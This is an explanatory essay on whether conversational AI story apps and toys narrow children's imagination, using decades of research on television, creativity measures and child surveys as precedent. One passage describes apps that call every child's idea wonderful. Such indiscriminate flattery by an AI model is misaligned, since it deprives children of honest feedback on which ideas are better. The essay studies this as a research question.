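# Whether conversational AI narrows children's imagination, and what research on television can tell us

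## The question, and how imagination is measured

Conversational AI is software built on a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) that replies to a person's words with newly generated speech or text. Children use it in chatbots, story apps, smart speakers and toys, and some make up stories with it. It is an open question whether this enriches or narrows a child's own imagination. From the 1950s on, researchers asked a similar question about television, which was whether it encouraged children's make-believe or replaced it with ready-made stories. Their findings are the closest precedent for the debate about AI.

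The worry about television starts from imaginative play, also called pretend or fantasy play, in which children treat objects, people or places as something they are not, such as a stick as a sword, a little brother as a dog, or the space under the table as a cave. A television programme gives children a script for this play, a ready-made sequence of characters and events that they can re-enact instead of inventing their own. Children who watch a hero defeat a robot in the morning can spend an hour in the garden that afternoon acting out the same fight without making much up.

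*The influence of television, video games, and the internet on children's creativity* (2013), a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the development of imagination, reviews research on whether media stimulate or reduce creativity. It finds that heavier media use generally goes with lower creativity, particularly for "lean-back" media such as television. The main exception is educational programmes designed to teach creativity through imaginative characters. The association doesn't establish that television dulls the imagination, because less imaginative children may simply watch more of it.

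The worry about conversational AI is different, because there is no fixed script to re-enact. For example, a child says that a penguin is lost on an iceberg, and the app replies that a friendly whale swims up to help. The child likes the whale, so the app has it carry everyone to a cave, where they find a treasure map. Each event follows sensibly from the last, but the child has only had to agree since introducing the penguin. The fear is that a partner that can always supply a likely next event leaves the child little to invent, and that many children will end up with similar stories.

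Some children share the fear. For the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,018 UK children aged 8 to 17 in November 2025, and 49% thought that AI makes people their age less creative. *AI and young people's Everyday lives*, a fuller account of the same survey by the UK domain registry Nominet, reports that only 35% thought that it makes them less creative themselves. In the United States, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies and rates children's media, reports that 38% of teenagers who use AI say it leads them to generate fewer of their own ideas. That survey was about schoolwork, where a teenager may have little wish to generate ideas anyway. All of these figures are opinions, and it is hard to know which to believe when children judge their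 peers so much more harshly than themselves.

### Four outcomes that go by one name

To find out whether a medium affects children's imagination, researchers have to measure imagination, and the word covers at least four things: how much children pretend, what they pretend about, how original one child's ideas are, and how similar many children's ideas are to each other. A medium could change any one of these without changing the others.

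The amount of pretending is a different measure from its content. The children in the garden pretended for a full hour, so they would score high on amount, but the content came from that morning's episode. If television gave children scripts so exciting that they played for longer, the amount of pretending would rise even as the worry about scripts came true. A fall in pretending can be just as misleading, since a nine-year-old may give up make-believe for football.

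Psychologists use the term creative imagination for the capacity to produce many different, novel or unusual ideas, and they usually test it with stories, drawings or idea-listing tasks. This capacity is different from how much a child pretends. A child who pretends often may serve the same tea to the same bears every day, and one who hardly pretends at all may write very strange stories.

Sameness is a property of a group, so no test of a single child can detect it. Suppose thirty pupils each write a story with an AI app. Each story is livelier than the one the pupil would have written alone, but twenty-two of them contain a helpful whale. The class's stories have become less varied even though each one has improved. A separate body of experiments tests whether stories made with AI do converge in this way.

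### Scoring one short story

The standard measures are easiest to grasp on an example. Imagine a six-year-old, Mina, who has just watched a cartoon in which Captain Rusk, a fox with an aeroplane, rescues a stranded penguin from an iceberg. An adult asks her for a story, and she tells this one:

> Captain Rusk flew to the iceberg. The penguin was there. But it wasn't an iceberg, it was a giant's tooth! The giant had a toothache. So the penguin sang to him and the tooth fell out, and they all sailed home on it.

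One way to score the story is to count its imitative elements, which the child took from what she had just seen or heard, and its creative elements, which came from elsewhere. Here the coder finds three imitative elements (Captain Rusk, the flight to the iceberg, the penguin) and four creative ones (the tooth, the giant's toothache, the song, the voyage home), so 57% of the elements are creative.

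The ratio depends partly on the coder's judgment. Another coder might treat the iceberg that turns out to be a tooth as a borrowed element with a twist, and get a different result. "Creative" also means only that the element was not in the cartoon, so the giant may have come straight from last night's picture book. The ratio can mislead when researchers compare viewers with non-viewers, because children who never saw Captain Rusk can hardly borrow from the cartoon and will have almost no imitative elements, however inventive they are. It is more informative to compare the number of creative elements in each group. If viewers produce as many as non-viewers do, they have added the borrowed material to their own ideas rather than replaced them.

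Researchers can also use expert ratings instead of counting elements. Several judges, often teachers or writers, read all the stories in a study without knowing which child was in which group. Each judge separately marks every story for creativity, and the researcher checks that the judges broadly agree before averaging their marks. If three judges gave Mina 4, 4 and 5 out of 5, she would score 4.3. Unlike a count of elements, ratings reflect the quality of the whole story. The tooth, for example, is a better idea than a fifth character would have been. But judges who have never seen the cartoon may credit Mina with inventing the flying fox.

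For play observation, Mina has to act the story out. An observer watches for a set time, notes in each interval whether the child is pretending, and often rates how far the play departs from the things actually in the room. If Mina used a sofa cushion as the tooth and a broom as the oar, and pretended in eight of ten one-minute intervals, she would score well. So would a boy beside her who spent the same eight minutes re-enacting the rescue exactly as broadcast, unless the observer also recorded where the theme came from. Many disputes over play observation are about whether the observer recorded this.

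In the Alternative Uses Test, the researcher names an ordinary object and asks the child for as many uses for it as they can think of. Offered a towel, Mina might say: drying yourself, drying the dog, a cape, a tent, a rope, a bed for a snail. She would score six for the number of ideas. For rarity, the researcher compares her list with everyone else's and gives a point for each use that very few children named, so Mina would probably get one point, for the snail bed. The two scores can rank children differently, because a child who lists nine ways to dry things scores higher than Mina on number but gets nothing for rarity. The test is quick, and researchers can repeat it with other objects. But it doesn't score stories, and it leaves out most of what goes into one, such as holding a plot together or caring what happens to a character.

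Measuring sameness requires comparing a story such as Mina's with other children's stories. A common method is to have a program turn each story into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, compute how close each pair of stories is, and average the results. A class of thirty, with one story each, yields 435 pairs.

If Mina instead tells the same story with an AI app, and the app supplies the line about the giant's tooth, the story is co-authored, meaning that child and AI each contribute characters, events or wording. Judges who see only the text will still give it 4.3, because the words are the same. But Mina has now contributed three creative elements instead of four, and all three follow from the app's idea. A high rating for a co-authored story is therefore poor evidence about the child's own imagination. To assess that, a researcher needs a record of who contributed what,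 or a second story that the child tells alone.

### How a language model continues a story

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Suppose the text ends with "The penguin was sad because it had lost its". The model might assign 30% to "mother", 25% to "way", 5% to "hat" and 0.01% to "trombone". In a hundred runs, about thirty would continue with "mother" and very likely none with "trombone". Developers can change the probabilities with a setting called temperature. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens even more, while a high one produces more unusual choices and, past some point, nonsense.

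The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model on a huge collection of text until it predicts the next token well, and then train it further to favour replies that people rate as helpful and suitable. The company behind a story app or toy usually adds written instructions that the child never sees, for example to speak as a cheerful bear, keep replies short and avoid anything frightening. The model processes these together with the child's words, so which continuations are likely depends on the training, the instructions and the story so far, which the child helps to create. Once Mina has said the iceberg is a tooth, a dentist becomes a fairly probable next character. The model tends towards the expected continuation of this particular story, even if the child has made the story very odd.

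Every child who watched Captain Rusk on television saw the same rescue, and nothing they shouted at the screen could change it. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, an article on AI in early childhood, says AI differs from older screen media in its open-ended dialogue, replies that fit the context, and apparent continuity between sessions. Because each child steers the conversation, each gets a different text from the same system. This removes the single shared script that was central to the worry about television, but the texts may still resemble one another because the same set of probabilities lies behind them all. Borrowing is also harder to trace. A researcher can check a hundred stories for imitation of television against one episode, but needs a hundred transcripts to check them for imitation of AI.

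### How many children use such systems

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT make up stories on request. Dedicated story generators build them from a few choices, such as the child's name and a favourite animal. Smart speakers tell stories by voice, though older voice assistants rely largely on prewritten replies. Common Sense Media (2026) describes AI toys as stuffed animals, robots, dolls and voice-activated devices that connect to the internet to simulate conversation, answer questions and tell stories.

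The best recent American figures are in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of these, 86% used AI in some form and 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Three quarters of the AI users had used it to create "images, videos, stories, music, or apps", but we can't tell from this figure how many had made a story. The Pew Research Center surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 47% had used chatbots for fun or entertainment, 57% to search for information and 54% to get help with schoolwork.

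British figures vary much more. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, puts AI use among children aged 8 to 17 at 56%. The survey for the UK Safer Internet Centre puts it at 97% for the same ages. The most likely reason is that the surveys define AI differently, because the higher figure includes voice assistants and the AI summaries in search engines. A narrower figure from Nominet is more useful for studying story-making. It shows that 24% of children aged 8 to 12 use a stand-alone AI app or service such as ChatGPT at least once a week. Ofcom also found that 11% of those aged 8 to 17 had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". That use is closer to the back-and-forth of shared storytelling than a search summary is.

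There are few figures on children's use of AI for stories specifically. The *Annual Literacy Survey* from the National Literacy Trust, a UK charity, found in early 2026 that 79.0% of young people aged 13 to 18 used generative AI, 59.5% of them weekly or more often. The Trust's 2025 research asked about particular uses, and 52.8% of those who used AI at least once a month used it for entertainment, which may or may not have included making up stories. These respondents were teenagers, well past the age when children pretend most.

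For younger children, researchers mostly have to ask the parents. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) reports a Common Sense Media poll of 1,578 parents of children aged 8 or younger, 29% of whom said their child had used AI for school-related learning. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) draws on a December 2025 survey about AI toys, answered by 1,004 parents of children up to age 8. Education Week's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026) reports that 49% of them had bought such a toy or were considering it, so the figure doesn't show how many had bought one. The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) takes its headline from a British Standards Institution poll, but that poll covered children up to 16 and any AI-enabled toy or learning device, which might well include a teenager's tablet.

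Sales figures are even less reliable. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, gives an estimate of 22 million AI toys sold worldwide in 2025, including 10 million for educational purposes. The estimate comes from a market-research firm, but SNS Insider's *Smart AI Toy Market Size & Trends* lists 22 million units for entertainment and a separate 10 million for education. The firm's category also includes robots and coding kits, many of which may not be able to converse. Another vendor's report, sold through MarketPublishers, puts production of "AI interactive toys" that year at about 34.36 million, with an average price of around 80 dollars. Both reports support a rough estimate of tens of millions of toys a year, but not a more precise figure.

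## Why a ready-made story might shrink or feed imagination

In *Influence of TV on Daydreaming and Creative Imagination* (1994), the Dutch researchers Patti Valkenburg and Tom van der Voort reviewed the research and sorted the proposed effects of television on children's imagination. According to the reduction hypothesis, television reduces imagination through one of several mechanisms. The stimulation hypothesis is that television enriches children's imagination by giving it material.

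Each mechanism rests on several assumptions and fails if any of them is false. It is therefore more useful to ask whether each mechanism applies to AI than whether the reduction hypothesis as a whole does. A talking toy bear shows no pictures, for example, so the mechanism that relies on ready-made images doesn't apply to it. But the bear can take up a child's afternoon as easily as a cartoon does, so the mechanism that relies on lost time could still apply.

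### How television might reduce imagination

The visualization hypothesis assumes that children make things up using mental imagery, the ability to construct and alter images in the mind with nothing there to look at. It also assumes that watching television doesn't exercise this ability, because the screen supplies the images. Greenfield, Yut and colleagues (1990), in *The Program-Length Commercial*, a study of cartoons made to sell toys, describe television as creating the images for the child. Suggate and Martzog (2020), in *Screen-time influences children's mental imagery performance*, restate the argument for modern screens and add that screens mainly stimulate sight and hearing, with less stimulation for touch and the sense of one's own body. A child who has stood on a cold beach, by contrast, can put the feel of the grit and the wind into a story as well as the view.

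The last step in this explanation has two versions. In the first, children who rarely construct images get worse at it through lack of practice, and all their stories suffer. In the second, the supplied images stay in mind, so a child who has just watched Captain Rusk finds it hard to picture any other fox. An experiment that lasts one afternoon can test only the second version, because a remembered image could affect a story told ten minutes later, while lack of practice would take months or years to show.

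It also matters whether the pictures or the plot limit children's imagination. Greenfield and colleagues report that critics of toy-based cartoons, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, blamed the plot because a ready-made story line gives children little reason to think up their own. The researchers blamed the pictures, because in earlier experiments children had borrowed more from televised stories than from stories in print or on audiotape. If the researchers are right, an AI that only talks should be fairly harmless, but if the critics are right, its stories may still limit children's imagination.

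Jerome and Dorothy Singer, American psychologists who studied television and make-believe for decades, proposed two other mechanisms. One is rapid pacing. A programme that cuts quickly from scene to scene leaves children no time for their own thoughts, which supposedly makes them less inclined to reflect or daydream afterwards. It is a big assumption that having no time to daydream during an activity makes children daydream less later. Table tennis leaves them no time to daydream either, and nobody worries that it has this effect.

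The other explanation, passivity, is that a ready-made fantasy takes little mental effort to follow, and that children who get used to effortless entertainment become unwilling to make the effort that invention requires. Both steps are open to doubt. A six-year-old following a rescue story has to make some effort to work out why the fox turned back and what the penguin is afraid of. And a child who makes little effort in front of the television may still make plenty when playing in the garden.

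The arousal hypothesis applies mainly to exciting, violent or frightening programmes. According to this hypothesis, they leave children too restless and impulsive to concentrate for long enough to develop an idea. The Singers studied restlessness and aggression alongside imagination in a 1986 paper on families and viewing. Arousal might well lower the quality of pretending but increase the amount, since a fight scene makes a lively game.

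Displacement is the loss of imaginative play because the medium takes up the time. It occurs only if television replaces another activity and that activity exercises the imagination more than television does. The first condition is easy to believe, given that Greenfield and colleagues put American children's viewing at about three hours a day in 1990. The second depends on what the child would otherwise have been doing, since losing an hour of squabbling or reading a comic is a smaller loss than losing an hour of pretending to be pirates.

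Education Week (2008) describes a version of displacement that depends more on when children watch television than on how much they watch. Teresa Belton, a research associate at the University of East Anglia, observed a group of children for several months and concluded that they turned to the television whenever they were bored. She thought that boredom is when children learn to entertain themselves by daydreaming. On this view, even twenty minutes of television could do harm if the child would otherwise have spent that time inventing something. But observing the children can't show what they would have done without a television.

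### How a story might feed imagination

The stimulation hypothesis draws on a theory that the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky set out around 1930 in a short book, published in English as *Imagination and Creativity in Childhood* (2004). He separated reproductive activity, which repeats what a person has seen or done, from combinatorial activity, which puts pieces of experience together in new ways. He thought imagination was combinatorial and never created anything from nothing. In the hut on chicken legs from Russian fairy tales, for example, huts and chicken legs are real, and only their combination is fantastic.

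Vygotsky drew from this what he called the first law of imagination, that it depends on "the richness and variety of a person's previous experience". He concluded that adults who want to encourage children's creativity should broaden what children see and hear. He also thought that children have poorer imaginations than adults, contrary to what many parents believe, because they have had less experience.

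By this reasoning, television can feed imagination by showing children characters, places and events that they would not otherwise meet. The children remember these and then combine them with other things they know, instead of just replaying them. The argument depends on that last step, and Vygotsky was confident that children take it. He granted that play often echoes what adults do, but held that children always rework what they borrow. One of his examples is a boy of three and a half who saw a lame man in the street. From things he already knew, the boy made up a story in which the man had fallen from a big horse onto a rock and needed medicine.

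For very young children, even copying may be progress. Greenfield and colleagues follow the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that imagination first appears as delayed imitation, in which a toddler acts out something that happened earlier. A two-year-old who re-enacts a cartoon at bath time has to hold in mind a scene she can no longer see, which is less of an achievement for an eight-year-old.

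The law of experience supports television less than it first seems to, because the law is about variety. A child who watches a fox rescue somebody in thirty episodes has gained less material for imagination than one who has spent a morning at a harbour. Vygotsky also described a second link between imagination and experience, which fits better with the visualization hypothesis. People can picture a desert they have never visited from someone's description, and doing so takes imagination. Someone who watches a film of the desert gets a more accurate picture but imagines less. Television could therefore give a child more ideas but less practice at imagining, and the net effect would depend on which the child needed more.

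The new material doesn't help straight away either. Vygotsky quotes the French psychologist Théodule Ribot, who held that inventors gather experience and then go through a period of incubation, which lasted seventeen years in Newton's case, before the idea comes. Children's games take less time to incubate, but if they need any quiet interval at all, a medium that keeps delivering new material could take away the time children need to combine it.

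### Doing the work for a child, or teaching it

The mechanisms described so far push all children in the same direction, but Gavriel Salomon, an Israeli educational psychologist, gave a reason in *Interaction of Media, Cognition, and Learning* (1979) to expect the effect to depend on what a child can already do. He proposed that a medium can supplant a mental skill by carrying it out in full view. When a camera zooms in on one face in a crowded painting, it does on screen what viewers would otherwise do by directing their attention. A child who finds it hard to pick out details sees how it is done and may learn to do it, while a child who already can no longer has to do the work.

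Vygotsky's theory of learning leads to a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *Mind in Society* (1978), a collection of his writings in English, he imagines two ten-year-olds who can each solve problems at the level of an average eight-year-old. When an adult helps them by showing part of the method or asking leading questions, one child solves problems at a twelve-year-old's level and the other at a nine-year-old's. Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can do alone and with help the zone of proximal development. It is four years wide for the first child and one year for the second, although an ordinary test would rate them equal.

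The help is supposed to become unnecessary. Vygotsky held that every higher mental function appears twice, first between people and later inside the child. Suppose Mina can tell a story with three events by herself, and one with six if her grandfather keeps asking "And what did the giant do then?" After he has asked often enough, she begins to ask herself the question and can tell the longer story alone.

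Vygotsky supported this with research by the American psychologist Dorothea McCarthy, which found that children aged five to seven could do alone what children aged three to five could do only with guidance or in a group. This fits the theory, but the same pattern would appear if the help had made no difference and the children had simply grown up. The theory also gives the helping role to adults and more capable peers, who can see where a child is stuck. A television programme can't see this, so it can help a particular child at the right level only by luck.

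Greenfield and colleagues nevertheless extended the idea to television, which they treated as a cultural tool, something a society makes that helps a child use a skill she is still learning. Combined with Salomon's idea of supplanting, this leads to the prediction that the medium will help children who can't yet do something and hold back children who can. For example, suppose an app's suggestions lead every child to a story with about five events. A child who manages three alone gains two, while a child who manages eight alone loses three if she lets the app lead.

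The prediction came from mixed results in a study that Greenfield and colleagues had not planned as a test of it. After a cartoon, first-graders gave toy characters more thoughts, feelings and speech, while second-graders tended to do the opposite. The researchers suggested that television helps with whichever skill is just emerging, and that children start inventing physical things such as characters before they start inventing thoughts. Yet the cartoon and its matching toys greatly reduced the share of characters that first-graders invented themselves, and had no such effect on second-graders. If more skilled children lose more, the second-graders' share should have fallen at least as much.

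Any test of this idea also has to account for regression to the mean. The children who do worst on a first story include some who were tired or shy that day, so as a group they will tend to do better the next time. Similarly, the children who do best at first will tend to do worse the next time. A study that compares the same children before and after using a medium will therefore seem to show that the medium helps weak storytellers and harms strong ones, even if it has no effect. Only a comparison group that doesn't use the medium can rule this out.

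In *Partners in Cognition*, an article about computers that assist thinking, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson distinguish effects *with* a technology, which appear while a person works with it, from effects *of* it, which remain when the person works alone. They argue that both depend on the person's mindful engagement in the partnership. This distinction suits conversational AI better than television, and it is another reason to have a child who has co-authored a story tell the next one alone.

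### When everyone remembers the same pictures

Another argument against television concerns the material children imagine with, rather than their skill at imagining. A popular programme gives millions of children the same images to remember, and they all draw on them when they make something up. Each child may be combining ideas just as Vygotsky described, but the results are less original because the children are working from the same images.

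The argument depends on what originality means. If an idea is original when few other people have it, as in the rarity score of the Alternative Uses Test, then a child's originality depends partly on what the other children have seen. Suppose twelve children in a class of thirty borrow a flying fox from last night's programme. Of the 435 possible pairs of children in the class, 66 then share that idea. If each of the twelve had borrowed a character from a different old picture book at home, there might be no shared ideas. All twelve would look more original, even though they had borrowed just as much.

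Children's shared memory of a story is a weaker objection if "original" means new to the child. A girl who puts the flying fox in charge of a hospital has had a new idea, even if many of her classmates are also playing with the fox. A shared story also lets children who have never met start a game together, because they all know who the fox is and what he does.

Greenfield and colleagues concluded that television and its toys probably change the source of children's imagination more than its quantity or creativity. Some of the stories they had scored as creative turned out to borrow from other media. One pair of children, for example, had used their toys to re-enact *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. The researchers also pointed out that the new source is an institution more remote from the child than family and friends. A company that runs a language model is also more remote in this way.

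With AI, the shared memory would take a different form, because no two children get exactly the same text. But suppose the app offers a helpful whale to nine children in the class and seven accept it. Then 21 pairs of children have a whale in common, fewer than the 66 with a fox, but no child can know that the others were offered one. Children who are tired of the flying fox can decide to avoid him, but they wouldn't think to avoid the whale as a cliché if they believed it was their own idea.

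### Which assumptions hold for AI

The table compares television with three uses of AI that differ enough to need separate treatment: making up a story with the child by voice, doing the same while also drawing pictures, and writing a whole story on request.

| Assumption | Television | Voice only | Voice and pictures | Whole stories on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The medium supplies the pictures | Yes | No | Yes, often after the child has spoken | Only if illustrated |
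| It sets a fast pace | Often | If it fills pauses | If it fills pauses | Not if the child reads |
| The child can be passive | Yes | If the child just accepts offers | If the child just accepts offers | Yes, after the request |
| It arouses or frightens | Some programmes | Seldom, if the filters work | Seldom, if the filters work | Depends on the request |
| It takes time from imaginative play | Yes | Partly, since it can be play | Partly, since it can be play | Yes |
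| It adds to the stock of ideas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It adjusts help to the child | No | It can | It can | Barely |
| Many children get the same material | Identical | Similar | Similar, perhaps in one drawing style | Similar |

When an AI uses only voice, the child has to picture the iceberg, so the visualization hypothesis gives no reason for concern. Vygotsky valued this kind of imagining from description. An AI toy is a less clear case because it has a body. Greenfield and colleagues expected toys from a programme to act as visual reminders of its plot, and a talking doll of a cartoon hero could remind a child of the pictures in the broadcast.

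A conversational app waits for the child to answer, but it can still move too fast, leaving the child no more time to think than television does, because software often treats a short silence as the end of a turn. If a six-year-old needs five seconds to decide what lives inside the tooth and the app allows two, the app will supply the answer.

Dialogue lets a child invent parts of the story but doesn't require it. A child who says "yes" to each new event is about as passive as one watching a cartoon, while a child who keeps changing the story is working hard. Passivity therefore isn't a fixed property of the app or the child, and researchers would have to measure it from one exchange to the next.

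Pictures from an AI differ from television pictures in their timing. Captain Rusk's face was on the screen before any viewer could imagine it, whereas an app can draw the giant after Mina has described him, so she has to imagine him first. But the drawing also fills in everything she left open, such as his beard and the colour of his boots, and she may picture only that giant from then on. The drawing could also feed her imagination. If it shows a beard and Mina objects that her giant doesn't have one, she has had to look at her own image more closely than she would have without the drawing.

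A whole story on request is the most useful case for separating the theories. On the passivity account, this should be the worst of the three uses, because the child contributes a sentence and then listens. On the visualization account, an unillustrated story is as harmless as a book read aloud. On the displacement account, the effect depends on what the story replaces. A child loses little imaginative play by giving up a cartoon episode, but a good deal by no longer lying awake making up stories.

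All three uses can give a child new ideas, though perhaps fewer than one might expect from an endless supply of stories. A child who loves foxes and asks for stories about them gets more stories about foxes. The writer of a good television programme can introduce a subject no viewer asked for, such as a lighthouse. A language model can draw on far more information about lighthouses than the writer can, but it tends to continue the story the child has already begun.

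### Mechanisms that television lacked

Conversational AI answers children, which television never did, so it could affect imagination in ways that Valkenburg and van der Voort had no reason to consider. This is conjecture based on how the systems behave.

A child may defer to the AI because it speaks in complete sentences, never gets stuck and seems to know how stories go. A child who is unsure whether an iceberg can be a tooth may drop the idea when the app mentions a cave. Friends would have argued about it, and the tooth might have stayed in the story. But the kind of help Vygotsky described also needs a more capable partner whose lead the child is willing to follow. A child could learn from such a partner if it asks questions, but stop offering ideas if it tells the child what happens next.

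A child may also become fixed on the first suggestion. Suppose the app asks where the penguin should hide and adds, "Maybe in a cave?" The child says no and proposes a tunnel. She hasn't deferred to the app, but she is still thinking about holes in the ground and doesn't consider the top of a windmill. This resembles the visualization hypothesis, in which television images stay in a child's mind, except that here words are enough to cause the effect. The suggestion also arrives while the child is thinking, whereas a television programme is usually over before the game begins.

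An app's training and instructions may lead it to call the giant's tooth a wonderful idea and then say the same of the fourth whale. If every idea gets the same praise, the child can't learn from it which ideas are better, and has less reason to look for another after the first. But a shy child who expects to be laughed at may need that praise to say anything at all. Praise could easily raise the number of ideas while lowering their originality.

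### Predictions that evidence could refute

The accounts disagree about enough for research to separate them.

- If ready-made pictures do the damage, children should have fewer ideas of their own after watching a story than after hearing it, and an AI that draws should do more harm than one that only talks. An obvious objection is that a story without pictures simply gives children less information to borrow.
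- If passivity does the damage, an app that keeps asking the child what happens next should do less harm than one that supplies the events. Researchers would have to decide by lot which child gets which app, because children who contribute more of their own accord were probably more imaginative to begin with.
- If displacement does the damage, the time spent on imaginative play should fall when the medium arrives, and children who play just as much as before should show no loss.
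- If the stimulation hypothesis is right, stories told after a programme should contain more borrowed elements and at least as many creative ones.
- If Salomon and Vygotsky are right together, weaker storytellers should gain and stronger ones lose, relative to similar children who did without the medium. Researchers need to measure skill beforehand. Otherwise they could explain any result by deciding afterwards which children had the skill.
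- If an AI teaches children to tell stories, they should tell better ones alone a week later. If it only assists them, the improvement should disappear with the app.
- If a shared model acts like a shared broadcast, stories by children who use the same model should resemble each other more than stories by children who use different models, even when judges rate every story highly.
- If children become fixed on the AI's first suggestion, letting them give an idea of their own before the app speaks should remove much of the effect. If they mainly defer to it, they may abandon their own idea anyway.

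## What observers saw in children's play after television

The most direct way to find out whether children re-enact television scripts is to watch them play or read the stories they make up. Teachers and researchers who did this came to opposite conclusions. Some saw children repeat the same televised fights day after day. Others saw children borrow a hero and change nearly everything around him. Some of these heroes came from cartoons that teachers were trying to keep out of the classroom.

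### Cartoons made to sell toys

Complaints that play had become scripted were loudest in the United States after a change in the advertising rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, had long objected to "program-length commercials", programmes that mix selling and storytelling so closely that they amount to advertisements. In 1974 it concluded that very young children can't tell programmes from advertising and told broadcasters to keep the two apart. *TV Shows Are Full-Length Ads, Group Alleges* (Currence, 1983) reported a complaint by the campaign group Action for Children's Television that *Pac-Man*, *The Smurfs* and other cartoons broke the rules.

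In August 1984 the FCC dropped its limits on television advertising, reasoning that viewers would stop watching if stations showed too much of it. In *Action for Children's Television v. F.C.C.* (1987), a federal appeals court noted that the FCC had not mentioned its policy on advertising to children when it made this change. The FCC had confirmed in 1986, in two sentences and parts of two footnotes, that this policy had ended too. The court ordered it to give a proper explanation for ending the policy.

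Companies had traditionally made toys of characters who were already popular, but *The Protection of Commercial Speech and the Regulation of Children's Television* (Weintraub, 1988) cites an estimate of 75 programmes created to sell toys. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), the producer of the *G.I. Joe* cartoon belonged to the advertising agency of Hasbro, which sold the toy. Time reported that *Transformers* helped Hasbro reach sales of $214 million in a single year. Congress brought back limits on advertising minutes in 1990, but Education Week reported that campaigners were disappointed with the FCC's proposed definition of a program-length commercial, which allowed a cartoon about a toy as long as no advertisement for that toy ran during it.

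The Smurfs and many superheroes were already on television by 1984, so that year is a poor dividing line for comparing children's play. There was also hardly any research. Greenfield and colleagues, who ran an experiment with Smurf toys and a Smurf cartoon, noted in 1990 that nobody had yet published a study of how toy-based programmes affected children psychologically. Critics had to rely on what parents and teachers told them.

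Johnson's *TV action figures raise concerns* describes research by Russ Laczniak, a marketing professor at Iowa State University, who found that some parents disliked how these programmes fixed what each toy could do. A child won't use the green figure to fix a jeep, for example, because the purple one is the mechanic on television. If the parents are right, the programme limits the game even when the child makes up the plot.

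In *The Dangers of Interactive Toys*, Carlsson-Paige and Levin (1988) discussed toy guns that responded to signals from a television programme. Children fired them at characters whose torsos lit up as targets. Carlsson-Paige and Levin thought such toys impaired children's imagination and wanted them banned. Weintraub compares these toys with *Winky Dink and You*, a 1950s programme for which children laid a clear plastic sheet over the screen and drew on it with crayons. When Winky was trapped at the edge of a cliff, he asked them to draw him a bridge. The makers of both programmes decided what children should do next, but *Winky Dink* viewers still had to decide what the bridge looked like.

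### Teachers' reports of war play

Nancy Carlsson-Paige and Diane Levin, who taught education at two Boston-area colleges, began their research because teachers kept telling them that children's play had changed. Around 1991 they sent teachers of young children a questionnaire about *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*. Education Week's *A Bad Influence?* (1995) reports that 95% of the teachers were concerned about the programme. Carlsson-Paige and Levin then turned to *Mighty Morphin Power Rangers*, a live-action series about teenagers who transform into martial-arts heroes. Of 56 teachers, 88% worried about its effects on their pupils and 96% said that violence among the children had increased. By 1995 the researchers had more than 200 questionnaires, and Levin could think of only three positive comments.

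Levin summarised what teachers said about the play in a 1995 article in Exchange, a magazine for people who run childcare centres. Children imitated the fighting and brought "little creativity, problem solving, or imagination" to it. Some seemed unable to think about anything else all day, and where teachers banned the Rangers, children sneaked them back in. Carlsson-Paige and Levin argued that young children find such programmes hard to work into games of their own, so they "imitate more and play less".

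These reports deserve some weight, because teachers watch the same children for hundreds of hours, far longer than most researchers do. But the percentages concern worry and violence, not imagination. Teachers are also bound to notice a karate chop, but may miss a child quietly pretending to be a Ranger who runs a shoe shop. Most of the teachers disliked the programme, and the questionnaire asked them about its effects. Because they shared this dislike and noticed the same kind of incident, their two hundred reports are not independent pieces of evidence.

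Shin (2004), in *Predictors of Visual Media Use and Their Effects on Imaginative Playfulness*, however, found no systematic relation between what 202 American preschoolers watched and how playful their teachers rated them. Parents or other carers listed everything each child had watched in a week and returned the lists in sealed envelopes. Their 43 teachers then rated the children individually for playfulness, which covered imagination, spontaneity, joy and humour. The study does not decisively answer Carlsson-Paige and Levin, because fewer than a quarter of the families approached took part, and because the measure was so broad that a cheerful, funny child could score well while playing Power Rangers every day.

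A study of four-year-olds by Guddemi (1985) supports the charge better than the questionnaires do. As Shin describes it, children who watched little television played a wider range of themes and started more of them. In games with themes from television, children were much less flexible than in other games about who could play, what the characters could be and what could happen. The first result may only mean that families who limit television differ in other ways. That explains the second result less easily, because it compares games rather than children, but it could still reflect what games based on television tend to be about. James and McCain, who observed preschoolers in 1982, found that such games often involved superheroes. A chase with a hero and a villain may have stricter roles than a game of shops, even if the hero doesn't come from television.

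In *The War Play Dilemma* (1987), Carlsson-Paige and Levin argued that children can use war play to work through their own ideas about power and danger, provided they control the game. They did not think war play was bad in itself, or that banning it would work. In a later article published by the campaign group Fairplay, Levin described a boy called Jules, who thought that the bad guy was simply bad and that the good guys could hurt him as much as they liked because they were good. In *Exchange*, she advised teachers to offer children open-ended materials and new things for the fighters to do. That advice makes sense only if children who are stuck repeating a script can move beyond it with a little help.

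### Heroes before television

To learn what play was like before television, French and Peña (1991) interviewed adults about the heroes they had played as children. According to Shin, those who had grown up with television remembered more heroic adventure games than the generation before them, and more of their heroes were fantasy figures rather than real people. Interviews with women born between 1920 and 1950 are consistent with this. One of the interviewers writes in Next Avenue that all of the women mentioned real women as heroes, such as mothers, sisters and aunts.

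Decades of retelling may have distorted adults' memories of childhood games. A woman may remember the one afternoon when she played Joan of Arc and forget a hundred afternoons of playing house. Even if the memories are accurate, they would show that the subject of play changed, and perhaps that there was more adventure play, but not that children became less inventive. A boy who pretends to be a flying robot is, if anything, imagining something further from his surroundings than a boy who pretends to be his uncle.

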